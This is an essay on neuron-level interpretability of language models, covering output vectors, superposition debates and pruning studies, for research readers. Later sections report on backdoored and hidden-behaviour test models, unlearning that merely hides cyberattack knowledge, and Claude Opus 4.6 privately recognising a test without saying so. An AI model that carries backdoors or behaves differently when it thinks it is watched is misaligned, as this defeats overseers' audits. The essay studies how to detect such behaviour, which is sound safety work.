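Researchers usually describe a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look instead at what it adds to the residual stream. Whenever a given neuron is active, it adds a multiple of the same vector w.

They translate this vector into words with the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the method nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer moves, and averages the result over many texts. This gives a matrix J that describes the layer's typical influence on the final layer. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix U, which turns the final layer into a score for each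 token, shows which words a change makes more likely. For a neuron with vector w, the scores are

U J w

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds the negative of its output weight vector, −w. Interpreting the neuron from the words that w promotes would therefore get the sign of its effect wrong.

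Shone and Dunlap report three findings:

- A neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to another layer, across most layers.
- Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

The first finding is consistent with the older observation that neurons fire for unrelated inputs at different times, as the John neuron does. The example shows that different inputs can require the same output, so a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs may have a single function. Explaining why it fired on a particular occasion still requires looking at the context.

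A neuron might fire for unrelated inputs that don't call for the same next word, such as French words and closing brackets. This could happen in at least three ways. The neuron's output vector w might contain both concepts, so the neuron would add both every time it fired. The vector might contain only the French concept, so the neuron would add irrelevant information about French whenever a bracket appeared, and other neurons would have to correct it. Or the neuron's activation might be positive for French and negative for brackets.

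A rate of 1% is evidence against the first arrangement. The other two can still occur, because in both the neuron adds at most one of the concepts at a time. To find out how common they are, one would have to check, in every situation where a neuron is strongly active, whether its output is useful.

### Is there superposition in MLP neurons?

The toy network stored a cat and a bicycle in one unit by giving them opposite signs. If each object appears independently in 1% of pictures, both appear in only 0.5% of the pictures that contain either one. A unit in superposition would therefore rarely have to represent both concepts at once, which is what Shone and Dunlap found for real neurons.

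Counting poles instead of neurons hides cases where unrelated features share a neuron. The toy unit's positive pole represents only the cat and its negative pole only the bicycle, so Cammarata would count both as clean in his audit. His 90% figure can still be correct, and a reader who knows the sign can tell which object the unit represents, but the figure doesn't rule out unrelated features sharing neurons.

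Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saves. The stream also needs compression more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 MLP neurons write to a stream with 4,096 coordinates, or 112 neurons per coordinate, while each MLP has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

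Her other evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method for dividing a model's weights into separate components. It found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons, so the model may not have a shortage of neurons. But the count could also be low because VPD merged or missed some components.

Linsefors's view fits the toy experiments on computation, in which networks often handled only some features instead of sharing neurons among all of them. It also fits the work on agreement circuits, where single activations before the down-projection were useful units but single output coordinates were not. But a privileged basis could explain that difference whether or not the neurons are in superposition.

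The new evidence weakens the case for superposition as the default explanation of a mixed neuron, especially in InceptionV1. It doesn't establish how often unrelated features share neurons in large language models. A stronger test would be to apply Shi and colleagues' proposed decoder check to these models and examine whether later layers use the features it recovers.

### From readable neurons to an understood network

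Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, but its claims about the outlook for interpretability drew strong reactions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

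Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles whose job a researcher can name, while Hilton's 0.01% estimates how much of the model's whole operation anyone can explain. Someone could know that one neuron responds to Texas and another promotes capital cities without knowing how the connections between them produce "Austin" rather than "Houston". Potts is too dismissive if he means that neurons offer no practical advantage, since researchers can study them without first training an SAE. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found neurons useful for some safety tasks, such as detecting harmful text.

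All of these language-model results come from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't check whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading laboratories' closed models, but considers it reasonable to expect that some will.

The remaining unexplained neurons could matter more than their share suggests. Llama-3.1-8B has about 917,000 neuron poles. If 2–4% of them went unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, that would be 18,000 to 37,000 poles. The agreement circuit needed only about 200 neurons, so the unexplained neurons could contain many circuits of that size.

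## What these causes predict for frontier models

The most capable language models are closed, and their developers publish little about the designs. Predictions about these models therefore have to assume that they resemble models with published designs. This assumption is reasonable for the broad architecture, but less safe for details such as the activation function or how finely a router divides the text.

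| Cause | Published designs | Which way the theory pushes | How far its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of activity | Mostly gated neurons, which can go negative | No pressure towards one variable per neuron | The energy theorem needs nonnegative activity, so it doesn't apply |
| Cost of activity | Usually none | No pressure towards one variable per neuron | The theorem needs this cost too |
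| Weight decay | Common | Neutral between rotations of a code; less superposition in toy models | Partly, since the toy models have a single weight matrix |
| Features and neurons | Far fewer stream coordinates than tokens in the vocabulary, but more MLP neurons than coordinates | Overlapping directions in the stream, and perhaps shared neurons | Well for the stream; unclear for neurons, because nobody has a list of the features |
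| Sparse routing | Used in some models, not in others | Fewer unrelated features per neuron | Only if the router sends each expert a narrow range of text |
| Varied data | Web text, code, mathematics | Both ways | Poorly, because the range argument also needs an activity cost |

Varied data fills in missing combinations of features, which favours separate neurons, but it also contains many rare features, which favours superposition. Varied text also gives the model many tasks to learn, which favours a straight direction for each variable but not necessarily a separate neuron.

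With gated neurons, a penalty on activity may favor sharing instead of separate neurons. When the cat and the bicycle each appeared in 10% of pictures, two separate neurons used 0.20 units of energy and one shared nonnegative neuron used 1.18. A shared gated neuron needs no bias and uses 0.18. So if neurons can go negative, sharing saves a little energy as well as a neuron, but it causes an error when both objects appear.

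Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one nameable job, and he reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, including the very large Kimi K3. The table gives little reason to expect this of most neurons in a large model. Either his audits overestimate the share, or something not in the table is responsible. One possible cause, which he suggests, is that neurons merge related concepts instead of unrelated ones. Another is the privileged basis that the gate gives the neurons even without an energy penalty.

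### Do large models run short of neurons?

Heimersheim, who co-wrote the study of individual weights in sparse transformers, doubts that neurons will be enough. In a quickly written reply to Cammarata's essay, he argues that language models seem to perform more independent computations than they have neurons, if each fact they can look up counts as one, and he doesn't see how they could do this with only monosemantic neurons. He also worries that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of it.

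Heimersheim also objects that some of Cammarata's experiments were too small. They compressed a layer to as few as ten neurons and found no superposition, but he wouldn't have expected any, because superposition works well only with many neurons. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.32 among ten neurons, compared with about 0.008 among the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Heimersheim's point is fair for random directions and for computing in superposition, though Elhage and colleagues' toy models stored features in superposition with only two hidden units.

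Comparing the number of features with the number of neurons also assumes that a model uses all its neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis examined the OPT family, which ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found many "dead" neurons that never activated on a large and varied collection of text, even in the largest model. Many of the remaining neurons in those layers detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. One part of a model can apparently have idle neurons while another has too few for its features, so a total for the whole model is a poor guide to whether a given layer has enough.

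### Larger models use a smaller share of more neurons

In November 2026, inneratom-ai tested how the number of neurons a model needs changes with its size. The group used 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts. It applied the pruning rule from Tigges and colleagues, whose own figures came from a single model, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

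In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as model size increased. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Average rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
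| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 18% |

The last column adjusts for the families' different size ranges, using the smallest and largest model in each. The families still differ by a factor of three, so they don't follow a single law that could be extrapolated to a frontier model. The number also rose between two mixture-of-experts Granite models, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

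Larger models leave a growing share of their neurons out of each prediction, and someone could cite this as evidence that networks are already clean. But the largest Gemma model still uses 286,000 neurons per prediction, and anyone who wants to explain a prediction has to account for them. Neither finding shows whether individual neurons have single meanings.

Allowing every model the same 2.9% rise in loss also makes the test stricter for larger models, because they start with a lower loss. If a small model had a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, the small model's loss could rise by 0.087 and the large one's by only 0.058. Some of the large model's extra neurons may also support predictions that the small model can't make. It would help to prune the large model until its loss matched that of the unpruned small model, then compare the neuron counts. If the large model needed fewer neurons,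 growth would have made the shared abilities simpler, even though the whole model had become more complicated.

The study is small and was the group's first post on the forum where it appeared. The trend in share holds across the dense families, which makes it more credible than a single comparison would, but the largest dense model has only 27 billion parameters. The group says it will next test the 90% figure with a labelling study.

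### Why wider models improve

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* whether superposition explains why larger models predict better. Their toy model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, except that some features are much more common than others. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means that a few features dominate.

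Suppose the hidden layer has m dimensions and the network stores only the m most common features, each at right angles to the rest. Its loss then comes from the features it has dropped. For α above 1, their total frequency falls roughly as

1/m^(α − 1)

If the network instead stores every feature in overlapping directions, its loss comes from interference. The squared overlaps are about 1/m at best, so the loss falls roughly as 1/m whatever the frequencies are, as long as α stays below about 1.5. The researchers confirmed both patterns in trained networks, switching between them by changing the weight decay. Strong decay left few features stored, while weak or negative decay, which pushes each feature's weights towards length 1, produced strong superposition.

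The two regimes make different predictions for language. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and found that their frequencies have an α close to 1, so a model that dropped the rare tokens would hardly improve as it got wider. Across four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. The squared overlaps between the tokens' directions in the models' final matrix also fell roughly as 1/m.

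That is good evidence of superposition among token directions, which is almost unavoidable when a model fits more than 50,000 tokens into a few thousand dimensions. It doesn't contradict Cammarata, because it isn't evidence about MLP neurons. Tokens are also a convenient stand-in for whatever features the model uses.

The result is mildly encouraging for someone trying to read the residual stream, because doubling the width halves the squared interference. The typical overlap is about 1/64 in a stream with 4,096 coordinates and about 1/128 in one with 16,384.

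Liu and colleagues observe that models above 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth. They expect the layers' processing to limit these models more than width does, so the 1/m rule may be a poor guide for them. They also suggest that developers could get better performance from smaller models by encouraging superposition, for example by keeping weight vectors at a fixed length. If this works, developers will have a commercial reason to pack features more tightly.

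Developers could also choose designs that are easier to read. Weight-sparse training produces small circuits but uses far too much computation for a frontier model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a more modest option, which confines potentially dangerous knowledge to specific modules that a developer can switch off. The developer knows what such a module does, having assigned its function, but its neurons can still be as mixed as any others.

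### What readable neurons have been good for

If neurons are readable enough, they should be useful without anyone first training a dictionary or a classifier. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open-weight models in their second post. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron, automated descriptions of it, and the words it makes more likely.

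The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons are useful when labels don't exist, such as when a new kind of misuse appears, but a developer who has labels should probably train a classifier with them.

Neurons did better at steering, which means adding a vector to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with the neurons' own output vectors worked about as well as steering with vectors from trained methods. This supports interpreting a neuron by its output, since the vectors changed behaviour as their descriptions implied. But a vector can steer a model well even if the model uses it for only part of that behaviour.

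They also audited fine-tuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. Researchers had planted flaws in the test models. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, partly because fine-tuning had reused functions neurons had learned in pretraining.

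The same comparison revealed a problem with "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers could have missed this, which is perhaps the best argument for examining their internals.

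These audits had access to the weights and an earlier version for comparison, which an outside auditor of a frontier model would lack. Narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces. A developer has both the weights and earlier versions, but can also use other tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method helped to reveal cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't say so. Because the method reads the residual stream rather than neurons, a frontier model can be partly readable even if its neurons are not. Methods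 that read neurons therefore have to be judged by how their results compare with those of such tools.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

A neuron's description is usually based on ordinary text, but developers most want to predict what a model will do in rare or new situations. testingthewaters argues that the choice of text is therefore decisive. An explanation that works on familiar passages may add nothing to what a person could guess from the prompt.

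An average can hide large effects on rare inputs. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, a test on 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The pruning results have the same weakness. If a 2.9% rise in loss fell entirely on 1% of the tokens, and those tokens started with average loss, their loss would nearly quadruple.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues had a related difficulty in *Ghost Hunt* when they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They built one direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. The experiment used directions, so it is only indirect evidence about neurons. It does show that a direction built from convenient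 prompts can detect a behaviour and still fail to control it.

Heimersheim argues, about interpretability in general, that methods which take no human concepts as input are unlikely to break suddenly as models grow. These methods depend on a mathematical structure in the network, and he sees no reason for that structure to change because a larger model uses alien concepts. The argument applies better to neurons than to their descriptions, because the architecture fixes the neurons and the vectors they write for every input, while the descriptions depend on the text and on human vocabulary. Heimersheim also expects methods that trace whole circuits to get gradually worse as models become more complicated.

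Another reply is that Tigges and colleagues' agents could use descriptions to write new text that activated neurons very strongly. But an agent that starts from a description will look for more of what the description covers. If a neuron for Colorado also responded to a secret trigger, searching for more extreme passages about Colorado probably wouldn't reveal the trigger.

Comparing a model with its base model is a more convincing reply, at least for fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that find a planted behaviour from the weights, so the auditor doesn't need to guess an input that triggers it. The comparison doesn't help with behaviour that emerged during pretraining, because there is no earlier clean version, or with new behaviour that arises from a new combination of familiar neurons.

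### Predictions that could fail

Sparser routing should make neurons cleaner even after we account for the router's sorting of tokens. To test this, one could train a dense model and models with different numbers of experts, all with the same number of active weights, and compare them at equal loss. Each expert's neurons would be compared with the dense model's neurons on the same tokens. The experts' neurons should still look cleaner, and the difference should grow with the number of experts. inneratom-ai's result from sorting tokens with a clustering algorithm gives some reason to doubt this prediction.

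An activity penalty should make neurons more modular only if their activations can't go negative. Testing this requires four models, with nonnegative or gated neurons and with or without the penalty. They should reach equal loss, because a penalised model could otherwise seem more modular just because it dropped features. The energy argument predicts that the penalty will reduce the number of unrelated features per neuron in the nonnegative model. In the gated model, it predicts little change, or even an increase in neurons that represent unrelated features with their positive and negative values, as in the cat and bicycle example. If the penalty helped both kinds of model equally, the need for a bias couldn't be the reason.

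If Liu and colleagues' toy model applies to language models, stronger weight decay should leave fewer features stored in overlapping directions. If models trained with very different amounts of weight decay had the same overlaps at equal loss, the toy model would be missing something important about language models. Language models also show strong superposition without the special weight growth that Liu and colleagues used to produce it.

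If the trend in Gemma 3 continued, a dense model with ten times as many neurons as the 27-billion-parameter version would need roughly 15% of them, or about two million per token, for the same 2.9% rise in loss. The exact figure is doubtful because model families differ, but it is more likely that larger models in the same family will need a smaller share of their neurons and a larger number of them. A larger model that needed a higher share, or a smaller number, would count against this prediction.

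Researchers could also repeat Cammarata's comparison of network sizes using language models. They would train models of several widths on the same text and ask judges who don't know the widths whether the inputs that activate each neuron have anything in common. If a shortage of neurons is the main cause of mixed codes, the narrow models should have more neurons that respond to unrelated inputs, not just neurons that respond to broader categories. Even the narrowest model would need thousands of neurons per layer to meet Heimersheim's objection about size.

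To test descriptions of neurons on unusual inputs, researchers could write the descriptions from ordinary text and then, without revising them, use them to predict a model's behaviour on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists, including patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards. AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours that Anthropic released in March 2026, could provide harder cases. The descriptions would fail the test if someone who had them predicted the model's behaviour no better than someone who had only read the prompt.
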